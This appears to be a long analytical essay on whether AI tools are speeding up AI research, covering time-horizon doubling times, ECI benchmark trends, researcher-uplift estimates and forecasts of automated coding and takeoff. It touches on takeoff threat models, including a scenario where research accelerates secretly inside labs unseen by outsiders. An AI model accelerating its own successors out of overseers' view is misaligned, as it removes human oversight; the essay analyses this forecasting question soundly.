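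AI very probably adds to research effort already, though nobody knows how much. Redwood Research's April guess of 1.55 for researcher uplift implies, under Greenblatt's weighting of labour and chips, that overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, puts the lower bound for coding uplift at about 1.04. If that uplift applied to all of a researcher's work, overall progress would be less than 2% faster, and a doubling that used to take four months would take about two days less.

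### From a speedup to a doubling time

Four months is a realistic starting point for the time horizon's doubling time. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because new models had kept to the faster trend that began in 2024. In the group's August model, the best ECI score rises by 15 points a year. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that is also a doubling every four months.

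Suppose first that four months is the doubling time without AI help. If AI makes overall progress s times as fast, each doubling takes 4/s months.

| Speedup of overall progress | Doubling time | Growth of the time horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 8-fold |
| 1.1 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | 12-fold |
| 1.7 | 2.4 months | 34-fold |

The speedups of 1.2 and 1.7 match the figures that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used for AI's effect in May and November 2026. A speedup of 1.1 saves only 11 days per doubling. After a year, it makes the time horizon about 23% longer than it would have been, which is far less than the usual measurement error of a factor of two. A speedup of 1.7 makes the horizon more than four times as long as it would have been after a year.

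A doubling time measured in 2026 already includes whatever help AI was giving. If AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 when Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months, the doubling time without AI was 4.8 months, and dividing four by 1.2 counts the same help twice. The AI Futures Project's model made a similar approximation until August by treating the current pace as the pace people would have achieved alone. The project replaced the approximation once it thought AI was having a noticeable effect. Otherwise, the model would have predicted the automation of coding too early.

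On a logarithmic chart of the time horizon, a constant speedup of 1.2 gives a steeper straight line, and only a growing speedup makes the line curve upward. Suppose the speedup rises steadily from 1 to 1.7 over a year. It averages 1.35, so the time horizon doubles about four times instead of three, the same total as with a constant speedup of 1.35. Halfway through the year, the constant speedup is ahead by only a quarter of a doubling, which would be very hard to detect. The paths separate clearly only in the second year, when the doubling time is 3 months with the constant speedup and 2.4 months or less with the growing one.

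### Delays between better tools and better models

A new coding agent can speed up research as soon as researchers start using it. The capability trend changes only later, when the company finishes a model that contains the results of the faster research. A constant delay postpones a bend in the trend without shrinking it. But if AI help is growing, the delay also makes the effect look smaller. Suppose research is 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI, the gain doubles every five months, and results take five months to reach a finished model. A model finished today then reflects the speedup from five months ago, which was only 1.2.

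In April, Anthropic used this delay to argue that even if AI had steepened the trend, the model responsible would have been an earlier one, not Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was assessing. Redwood Research objected that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, Mythos Preview should cause an even larger one.

Training also takes time, and faster researchers don't necessarily shorten it. If each generation of models needs four months of research followed by two months of training, doubling the speed of research cuts the cycle from six months to four, not three. Companies can overlap the two stages, but they still have to retrain a model before it benefits from most new algorithms. The August version of the AI Futures Project's model simulates the leading company's training run for this reason, which makes its fastest scenarios less likely.

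A shrinking delay between finishing and releasing models can be mistaken for faster research. Suppose a company finishes one model in January and another, with twice the time horizon, in July. If it releases the first in May and the second in September, the release dates suggest a doubling time of four months, when it was actually six.

### Slower growth in chips and staff

AI help may also arrive just as other sources of progress weaken. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training computation and staff to slow, which would slow progress if AI didn't make up for it.

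Kokotajlo had described another possible slowdown two months earlier, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 2024, AI companies began greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Kokotajlo thought this expansion could explain why the time horizon had been growing faster since then, but that it couldn't continue at the same rate once reinforcement learning took up most of the companies' training computation. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average at about that time. By April, the new models showed no slowdown in growth, so either he had the timing wrong or something else had offset the slowdown.

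The worked example can include such a slowdown. If larger training runs supply a third of progress and start growing half as fast, progress slows by a sixth, and the doubling time without AI rises from 4 months to 4.8. If AI then makes progress 1.2 times as fast, the doubling time returns to 4 months. The chart would show a straight line, even though a sixth of the progress is due to AI. With a speedup of only 1.1, the trend would flatten slightly, to a doubling time of 4.4 months. With a speedup of 1.7, the doubling time would still fall to 2.8 months. A slowdown of this size could therefore hide the speedup that Redwood Research's guess implied in the spring, but not a speedup of 1.7.

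### When ideas get harder to find

Another offset grows with the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster research uses up the easy improvements faster. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by adding people and chips at a roughly constant rate, which made up for each improvement being harder to find than the last. If progress speeds up, the difficulty rises faster, but the human workforce doesn't grow any faster.

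The effect can be large. Suppose that all progress comes from research, that research effort normally doubles every eight months, and that this is just enough for the time horizon to double every four. Each doubling then needs about 1.4 times as much effort as the one before. Now suppose AI doubles research effort once, on top of its normal growth, and never adds any more. After t months, progress is faster than it would have been by a factor of

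2 / (2 − 2^(−t/8)).

| Months after AI doubles research effort | Speedup of progress | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 months |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.6 months |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.0 months |
| 12 | 1.2 | 3.3 months |
| 24 | 1.1 | 3.8 months |

Research effort stays doubled throughout, but after a year progress is only 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI. By then the time horizon has doubled 4.4 times, compared with three times without AI and six times if progress had stayed twice as fast. In the long run, the trend returns to its old slope but remains two doublings, or eight months, ahead. A fixed boost to research effort therefore shortens doubling times only temporarily.

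For a speedup to last, AI's contribution to effort has to keep growing. On the same assumptions, it has to grow by about 23% a year to keep progress 1.2 times as fast, and double every year to keep progress 1.7 times as fast. The trend curves upward only if AI's contribution grows faster than that. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress takes a researcher uplift of four to nine times at the start, but perhaps ten times after several months at the faster pace.

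The argument that partial speedup should shorten doubling times is therefore incomplete if it rests only on AI adding to research effort. If AI help were useful but had stopped growing, it would shorten doubling times for a year or so, then affect them less and less.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project made this mistake in its forecast for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In the invented example above, that assumption would give six doublings in a year instead of 4.4.

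The group corrected the assumption in its December 2025 model, which predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. The milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do as much by itself as a company could if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted this milestone for January 2027 if the time horizon grew superexponentially, or September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model predicted December 2031.

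The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the five-year difference from the January 2027 date to a smaller effect from AI help before the milestone. It attributes about one year to slower growth in computing power and staff, another to treating the chips used for experiments as a separate input, and the last to new parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon.

The two years come partly from diminishing returns and partly from smaller speedups along the way. The old model estimated those speedups by interpolation. If a superhuman coder would make research four times as fast, the interpolation gave a twofold speedup for an AI halfway there on a logarithmic scale of effective compute. A programming error made the intermediate speedups too high, and even without the error, the old method gave higher estimates than the new one. The forecasters moved the milestone by two years because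 they changed their assumptions about partial automation, not because they had measured how much AI was helping. This shows how little evidence there was to constrain those assumptions.

### The August 2026 model

Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons, if only someone had run a good study of it every six months. Nobody had, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried the approach anyway with surveys and their own judgement. Their simple version assumes that the gain from AI, coding uplift minus one, grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift and d is the doubling time of the gain in months, then after t months

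coding uplift = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. He expects an Automated Coder, the AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers, to correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. The table changes one number at a time.

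| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, his lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4, the Anthropic survey's figure | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 7 months | February 2029 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The required uplift matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. This is an advantage of using uplift rather than the time horizon, because forecasters disagree widely about which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any would.

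The current uplift and its growth rate matter more, and both are poorly known. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the two-month doubling time implied by Anthropic's surveys to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term capability trend. They argue that staff exaggeration wouldn't matter unless it had grown over time, but it could well have. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower. METR's survey implies a doubling time of seven months, although it covered the value of people's work and not only their coding.

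If the extrapolation is right, doubling times should shorten well before the milestone. Kwa's simple formula and Greenblatt's weighting give a rough estimate of how much coding uplift speeds up overall progress, assuming coding takes half of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else. A coding uplift of 2 in August 2026 would make progress about 1.1 times as fast. An uplift of 9 in November 2027 would make it 1.6 times as fast, and at the milestone it would be 1.9 times as fast. A four-month doubling time would shrink to 2.6 months by November 2027, then only to 2.2 months by May 2028. These figures ignore diminishing returns, so doubling times would probably shorten less.

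The full model combines the work of people and AI agents at each level of capability and feeds the resulting speedup back into the growth of effective compute. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which makes the gain roughly exponential at first and superexponential near the milestone. Brendan Halstead, who co-authored the model, thinks a different bottleneck could limit the speedup, because AI systems may improve at technical work faster than they become reliable about what is true and what people want. This unreliability has already limited uplift, so the trend partly reflects it, but it could limit uplift more later.

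The group also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo's three methods gave similar dates, which he found reassuring. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the group acknowledges, people with a date in mind may choose parameters that lead to it. The members' overall forecasts still differed by more than two years, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

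The model may have allowed for too little partial speedup. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The group then inferred a 1.7-times speedup from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Does the speedup wait for the last tasks?

Some people expect little acceleration until AI can do nearly everything, because "a complex process can be bottlenecked by its slowest step" (from the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*).

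The table assumes fixed proportions and treats the growing share of researchers' work done by AI as taking no time. It uses Greenblatt's weights for the effect on overall progress.

| Share of researchers' work done by AI | Researcher uplift | Speedup of overall progress | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.04 | 3.8 months |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.6 months |
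| 50% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 months |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 months |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 | 1.5 months |
| 95% | 20 | 3.8 | 1.1 months |

Most of the speedup comes late. Going from 90% to 95% automation adds more to the pace of progress than the first 80% did. Strict bottlenecks make the effect of early automation easy to miss, but doubling times are still almost a quarter shorter by the time AI does half of the work.

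The economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason to expect an even smaller speedup at first. In their model, firms hand a task to machines as soon as machines become as cheap as people, so productivity rises only afterwards, as the machines improve faster than people do. Similarly, AI's share of research code could rise without raising output at first. Better agents would then save researchers time on work they have already handed over, so the speedup could grow even while AI's share of the work stays the same.

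One reply in the discussion of Amdahl's law is that milestones like the superhuman coder already account for the slowest step. An AI qualifies as a superhuman coder only when it is better than every research engineer at every pure engineering task, including the one it is worst at. It would probably surpass them at most of the other tasks earlier, so companies could gain a lot from it before it qualified.

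The fixed proportions are probably too strict for AI companies, where researchers can run extra checks or try a second version of an experiment when code takes little time to write. They also conflict with the largest recent estimate, that progress is 1.7 times as fast. Under the table's assumptions, that would require AI to do about 73% of researchers' work instantly, but Anthropic reported in September that Claude led only 26% of its research and development. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Claude also helps with much of the rest. But if the estimate is roughly right, progress has already sped up a lot while people still lead most of the work.

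## Have public measures of AI capability sped up?

The best public AI models have improved considerably faster since 2024 than before, as measured by both ECI and METR's time horizon. AI assistance is a poor explanation, because the faster pace began before coding agents could do much research work. The timing fits new training methods better. The tests may also have exaggerated the change.

### Eight curves and a test of prediction

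In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in ECI, in the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, in its own index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and in scores on WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of machine learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of these four measures. In the table, t is the time since the first model in the data, and the other letters are constants.

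| Curve | Formula | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Two separate lines | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Line with a possible bend | One line, or two that meet | The pace changes once at most |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
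| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace keeps rising, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve almost always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors over the next six months. It then repeated this process, adding one model at a time, to the end of the data. It also dropped individual models to see whether any of them determined which curve predicted best. The main results held when it filled in the days between releases, which prevents a company from seeming to progress faster just because it releases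 models more often.

Progress had clearly sped up on ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, and the two separate lines predicted best across the three. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best.

These results don't establish whether progress sped up all at once or gradually. Several curves that steepen continuously also predicted well, so the data can't rule out the gradual acceleration that steadily growing AI help would produce. The two-line fit also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose where to divide the models after reasoning was known to have worked. The WeirdML result is weak because only about a year of its data comes from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

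In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. If the recent pace is 15 points a year, as in the AI Futures Project's August model, the earlier pace was about eight points a year. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, this is equivalent to the doubling time falling from about 7.6 months to four.

The scores themselves show how unevenly the gains arrived.

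| Period | Change in the best ECI score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 125.8 (GPT-4) to 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 1 |
| April to December 2024 | 127.3 to 142.3 (o1) | 22 |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | 142.3 to 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 13 |

The first row shows unusually slow progress because it starts just after a big step, the release of GPT-4. Scores for single models are also uncertain, and GPT-4's could be anywhere from 115 to 133. Still, the table looks more like a jump in scores followed by faster, steady growth than like growth that kept accelerating. More than half of the gain since April 2024 came in the first eight months.

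### From seven months to about four

Growth in the time horizon has also sped up, though there is less agreement about when and by how much. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for models from 2019 to early 2025. The study noted that progress might already have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate was based on only six models.

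In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. By his figures, most of the acceleration came in 2025. Epoch AI instead estimated that progress sped up by 40% around October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. When METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, the estimate fell to about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. Each of these short periods contains only a few record-setting models, so one unusually good model can change the estimate a lot.

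At a doubling time of 3.5 months, halfway between the last two estimates, the horizon grows about elevenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold on the old trend. After two years, it would be more than ten times as long as on the old trend.

METR's update of November 2026 shows no clear further acceleration. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time is only slightly shorter than the earlier four months, and METR changed the tasks in between. Anthropic's internal index had changed more by then, with progress roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, according to the summary of METR's assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards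 Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

By early 2026, the tests had few tasks left that were difficult for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, so the new model could have been barely better or more than ten times better. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, roughly a working week.

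A horizon estimate becomes this uncertain when a model passes nearly every task, because the few failures give METR little information about where the success rate drops to 50%. In *General capability*, the essay that compares ECI to IQ, Lewis (2026) calculates that the horizon roughly doubles with each six-percentage-point increase in overall score. If all 228 of METR's tasks had equal weight, six percentage points would be about 14 tasks, so a few faulty tasks can noticeably change the estimate.

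Passing more tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon, because of how the curve is fitted. If Opus 4.6 had passed all the short tasks it failed, its estimate would have been about 25% lower. Failing a few easy tasks makes the curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% only at longer tasks. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose about 2.5-fold at 50% success but only about 1.4-fold at 80%. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* took this as a sign that noise had raised the better-known 50% figure.

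Adding harder tasks is slow and expensive. Nguyen and Fithian explain that METR typically has people make about four attempts at each task, and that for 29% of the 228 tasks it had too few valid completion times and used an expert's estimate instead. METR runs each model six times per task, then has people check suspicious runs for cheating, which usually takes at least one or two weeks. In May 2026, it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

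The old suite was not enough for the November update, so Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks produce some of the failures that the old suite had stopped producing. But the human times for these tasks are estimates, and someone has to judge open-ended work before it can be scored.

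Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If METR overestimated every task's length by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But none of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

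ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the chart would understate both the horizons of recent models and the speed of progress.

### A break that came too early

The main reason not to credit AI assistance with the 2024 break is its timing. Research takes months to reach a finished model, so AI help would have had to be substantial by late 2023 or very early 2024 to cause the break. Even in April 2024, programmers mostly had chatbots and autocomplete. Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code ten months later, and until then Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's production code. In the first half of 2025, AI still slowed down the experienced developers in METR's first trial.

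The uplift would also have had to be implausibly large. Under Greenblatt's weights, researchers would need an uplift of about 4.7 to make overall progress 90% faster. Anthropic's staff reported less than that for Mythos Preview two years later, and their answers probably overstated their real gain. Even the 40% acceleration in the time horizon would require an uplift of about 2.4, but the median estimate in Anthropic's September 2025 survey was 1.25.

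Reasoning models came at about the right time to explain a speedup. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 in December. AI companies were also turning to reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation to answer each question. Epoch AI warns that these changes overlapped, so it can't separate their effects by dividing models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones.

Comparing two OpenAI models helps separate the effect of reasoning methods from that of AI assistance. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, came out two months after o1 but scored 137.2 on ECI, five points lower than o1. OpenAI's researchers presumably had much the same AI tools while working on both models, so the later model's lower score is easier to explain by differences in how the models were trained and run than by better tools.

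Reasoning models also don't explain an earlier rise in the best ECI score, which went up five points between April and May 2024, from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Pro, four months before o1-preview. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so this rise may be noise. It could also mean that progress had begun to speed up for some other reason, such as better data or larger training runs.

Reinforcement learning could steepen the trend only temporarily, as Kokotajlo argued. It was cheap to expand at first because companies used so little of it. If it uses 1% of the computation for training a model, increasing it tenfold makes the whole run only 9% more expensive. The next tenfold increase raises the cost of the run by another 83%, and the one after that multiplies it by more than five.

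*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that the doubling time would lengthen again in 2026 or 2027, but by November 2026 it hadn't. The argument from dates applies only to the start of the faster trend. AI assistance could have helped sustain the trend later, as the first gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, since a model may need rewards for a great many attempts. Tasks that can be checked automatically are also convenient for benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics, areas where companies have deliberately tried to improve their models. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check automatically.

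WeirdML may be an example, even though a computer can check its answers. Companies have concentrated on training agents that use tools and try repeatedly, and WeirdML allows little of either. Its straight-line trend suggests that the acceleration didn't extend even to all programming tasks, although the record is too short to be certain.

Research includes a lot of work that no program can score. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as another example of work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. METR has only just introduced its tasks, so the results show a current weakness but not how fast models are overcoming it.

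*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the public trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At 80% success, the public horizons Naam estimates from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is imperfect because companies don't choose their internal tasks for clear instructions and automatic scoring. The public horizons are also estimates, not measurements on METR's tasks.

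A 33-fold gap can exist even if both horizons grow equally fast. The gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, performance on internal work would be about 18 months behind the benchmark. METR found something similar in other fields, where horizons grew exponentially but from different levels. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, but if the gap keeps widening, the public measures exaggerate how fast models are improving at research work.

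### An uneven scale

An uneven scale can also make steady progress look like an acceleration. Suppose the best model scores 100, 105, 110, 120 and 130 in successive years. The yearly increase doubles after the third year, from 5 points to 10. But if points above 110 are half as hard to gain as those below, progress has been the same every year.

Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's scale is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes, and the best models passed through that range around the time of the break. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in 2023, and GPT-5 had one of more than two hours in 2025. A small gain in ability could therefore have produced a large gain in the horizon around then.

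But that probably isn't what bent METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability from which tasks it passed, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, the estimates were almost identical to METR's published trend. In its standard method, METR assumes that difficulty rises smoothly with the logarithm of task length, so the method ignores the flat stretch and comes close to measuring ability. Nobody knows whether difficulty will continue to rise as smoothly on the longer tasks that METR needs now.

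Lewis proposes a distortion that could have affected both ECI and the time horizon. On some tests, a small gain in ability raises scores more than it does on others. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and scores on the longer ones may be more sensitive to ability because they require many steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its score on single-step tasks hardly changes, but its chance of completing 20 independent steps rises from 36% to 54%. Steady progress would then look like acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and Lewis finds that the acceleration begins near that transition.

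ECI changed at about the same time, as many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that they discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If new tests increasingly measured what reasoning models were good at, those models would rise above the old trend even if their general ability had grown at the same rate as before. WeirdML, a single test that discriminates less sharply, shows no acceleration, as one would expect if this explanation is right.

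The evidence for this distortion is suggestive, but Lewis calls it far from conclusive. ECI's formula gives every benchmark its own slope so that sharper tests don't inflate the scores. This correction works if the formula describes the benchmarks well. The formula assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness, so that on any given benchmark a rise from 50% to 73% represents the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis doubts that real benchmarks are so regular, but hasn't shown that the irregularities are large enough to create the 2024 break.

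The acceleration in 2024 was smaller than it appeared if Lewis is right, and reasoning models explain much of it if Epoch AI is right. Neither explanation depends on AI assistance. Lewis's objection also applies to later breaks in the trend, particularly on the time horizon, because METR's November update added much longer tasks to the old suite. If the trend bends where the old and new tasks meet, researchers will have to compare the models on one unchanged set of tasks before concluding that progress has sped up.

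## What did the absence of a visible acceleration show?

Through 2025 and early 2026, many observers reasoned that if AI were greatly speeding up AI research, capabilities would be rising faster than their old trend. The best models had improved faster since 2024, but the new pace looked steady. They concluded that AI's contribution was probably still small, and that a takeoff, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors until they far surpass people, seemed unlikely in the next few years. The first conclusion was sound for most of 2025, but the second was much weaker, because an effect that doubles every few months is hard to see until shortly before it is large.

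### Reasoning from a steady trend

Ryan Greenblatt made a version of this argument in August 2025. He had thought very fast progress was plausible that year, with the time horizon reaching eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short, or about eight months of progress at that year's pace. Greenblatt judged progress on software tasks to be somewhat faster than the historical rate, "but not much faster". He lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, and wrote that most scenarios for this now involved a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

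The fast progress he had imagined would have come from much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs, so its absence is little direct evidence about AI help. His own figures also show the time horizon growing about 50% faster in 2025 than it had historically. A very substantial AI speedup would have an effect of that size. People could say that no acceleration had appeared only because they attributed the faster pace to new training methods. The dates support that explanation for the break in 2024, but by late 2025 AI help could have accounted for some of the pace without changing the shape of the trend line.

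By the spring of 2026, Todd was calling an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal one could hope for (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). He compared the curve with estimates of how much AI was helping researchers. If AI made them 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast, which he described as "just starting to get noticeable". Anthropic reasoned similarly when it introduced its AECI measurements in April. It had only a few data points but considered the past trend steady enough that "a meaningful departure from the trend should be detectable".

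Some researchers were less reassured. In November 2025, Hjalmar Wijk of METR commented on Claude Opus 4.5 in a thread that wunan copied to LessWrong. He suspected that Anthropic's staff were exaggerating their gains and that agents could still handle only fairly short tasks. But the model was close to the top score on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, and he thought the company had provided very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. METR raised a similar worry in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report.

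Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the matter. At the workshop behind their report, in July 2025, people who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau could both explain away contrary evidence. If a model struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, optimists could blame poor software tools. If AI took over more research tasks, sceptics could reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. The report also describes a scenario in which research secretly speeds up enormously inside the companies and outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems are in use.

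### How large would a speedup have to be?

Suppose the best ECI score rises by 15 points a year. If AI makes overall progress s times as fast for t years, the best model ends up

15 × (s − 1) × t

points above the old line. A speedup of 1.1 adds 1.5 points in a year, and a speedup of 1.5 adds 7.5.

Scores also scatter around the line for reasons unrelated to AI help, such as the timing of releases and the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's record scores from April 2024, December 2024 and November 2025 lie up to 2.7 points from the best-fitting line with a slope of 15 points a year. Three models are a small sample, but 2.5 points is a reasonable working estimate of the usual scatter. The last column of the table shows how long a speedup takes to produce a gap of five points, twice that scatter.

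| Speedup of overall progress | Extra points after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Time to get 5 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 8 months |
| 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 6 months |
| 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 4 months |

A 1.1x speedup would not be visible on such a chart within three years, but a 1.5x speedup would stand out within a year if it lasted that long.

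Comparing slopes doesn't make small speedups much easier to find. If a company sets four records at even intervals over a year, and each score has a random error of about 2.5 points, the measured slope can easily fall anywhere between 8 and 22 points a year when the true slope is 15. A 1.2x speedup would raise the true slope to 18, well inside that range, and a 1.5x speedup would raise it to 22.5, just outside it.

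An illustrative Bayesian calculation, with invented starting probabilities, shows how much a flat record should change someone's mind. Suppose it is equally likely that there was no speedup, a speedup of 1.1 all year, a speedup of 1.5 all year, or a speedup of 1.5 that reached the models only in the last three months. The record counts as flat if the best model at the end of the year is less than three points above the old line. Assume also that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

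| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a flat record | Probability after a flat record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speedup | 25% | 88% | 38% |
| 1.1 all year | 25% | 73% | 31% |
| 1.5 for the last three months | 25% | 67% | 29% |
| 1.5 all year | 25% | 4% | 2% |

The last column is each starting probability multiplied by the chance of a flat record, then scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. A flat record is about 25 times as likely with no speedup as with a year-long speedup of 1.5, so it nearly rules out the year-long speedup. It is only 1.2 times as likely with no speedup as with a speedup of 1.1, and 1.3 times as likely as with the recent large speedup. The probability of the recent large speedup rises slightly because the scaling spreads the probability lost by the year-long speedup across the other possibilities.

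The strength of this evidence depends on the scatter. If the scatter were five points instead of 2.5, a flat record would be only four times as likely with no speedup as with a year-long speedup of 1.5. The strength also depends on how fast progress would have been without AI. If progress would have slowed by a sixth, as in the earlier example of slower growth in training runs, a year-long speedup of 1.5 would leave the record flat 38% of the time instead of 4%. Since research takes months to reach a finished model, a speedup that is recent on the chart may also have begun much earlier in the laboratory.

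In 2025, few estimates of AI's effect were large enough for the chart to rule out. Under Greenblatt's weights, the median gain of 25% in Anthropic's September survey would make overall progress about 9% faster, adding 1.4 points after a year. The steady trend ruled out effects several times larger than that, but couldn't distinguish an effect of that size from none.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

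In April 2026 a model finally rose clearly above the trend, and the debate that followed showed how little can be concluded from a single model. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with its earlier models on the AECI, which at the time combined about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new record, fitted one straight line to those up to a chosen model and another to those from that model on, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

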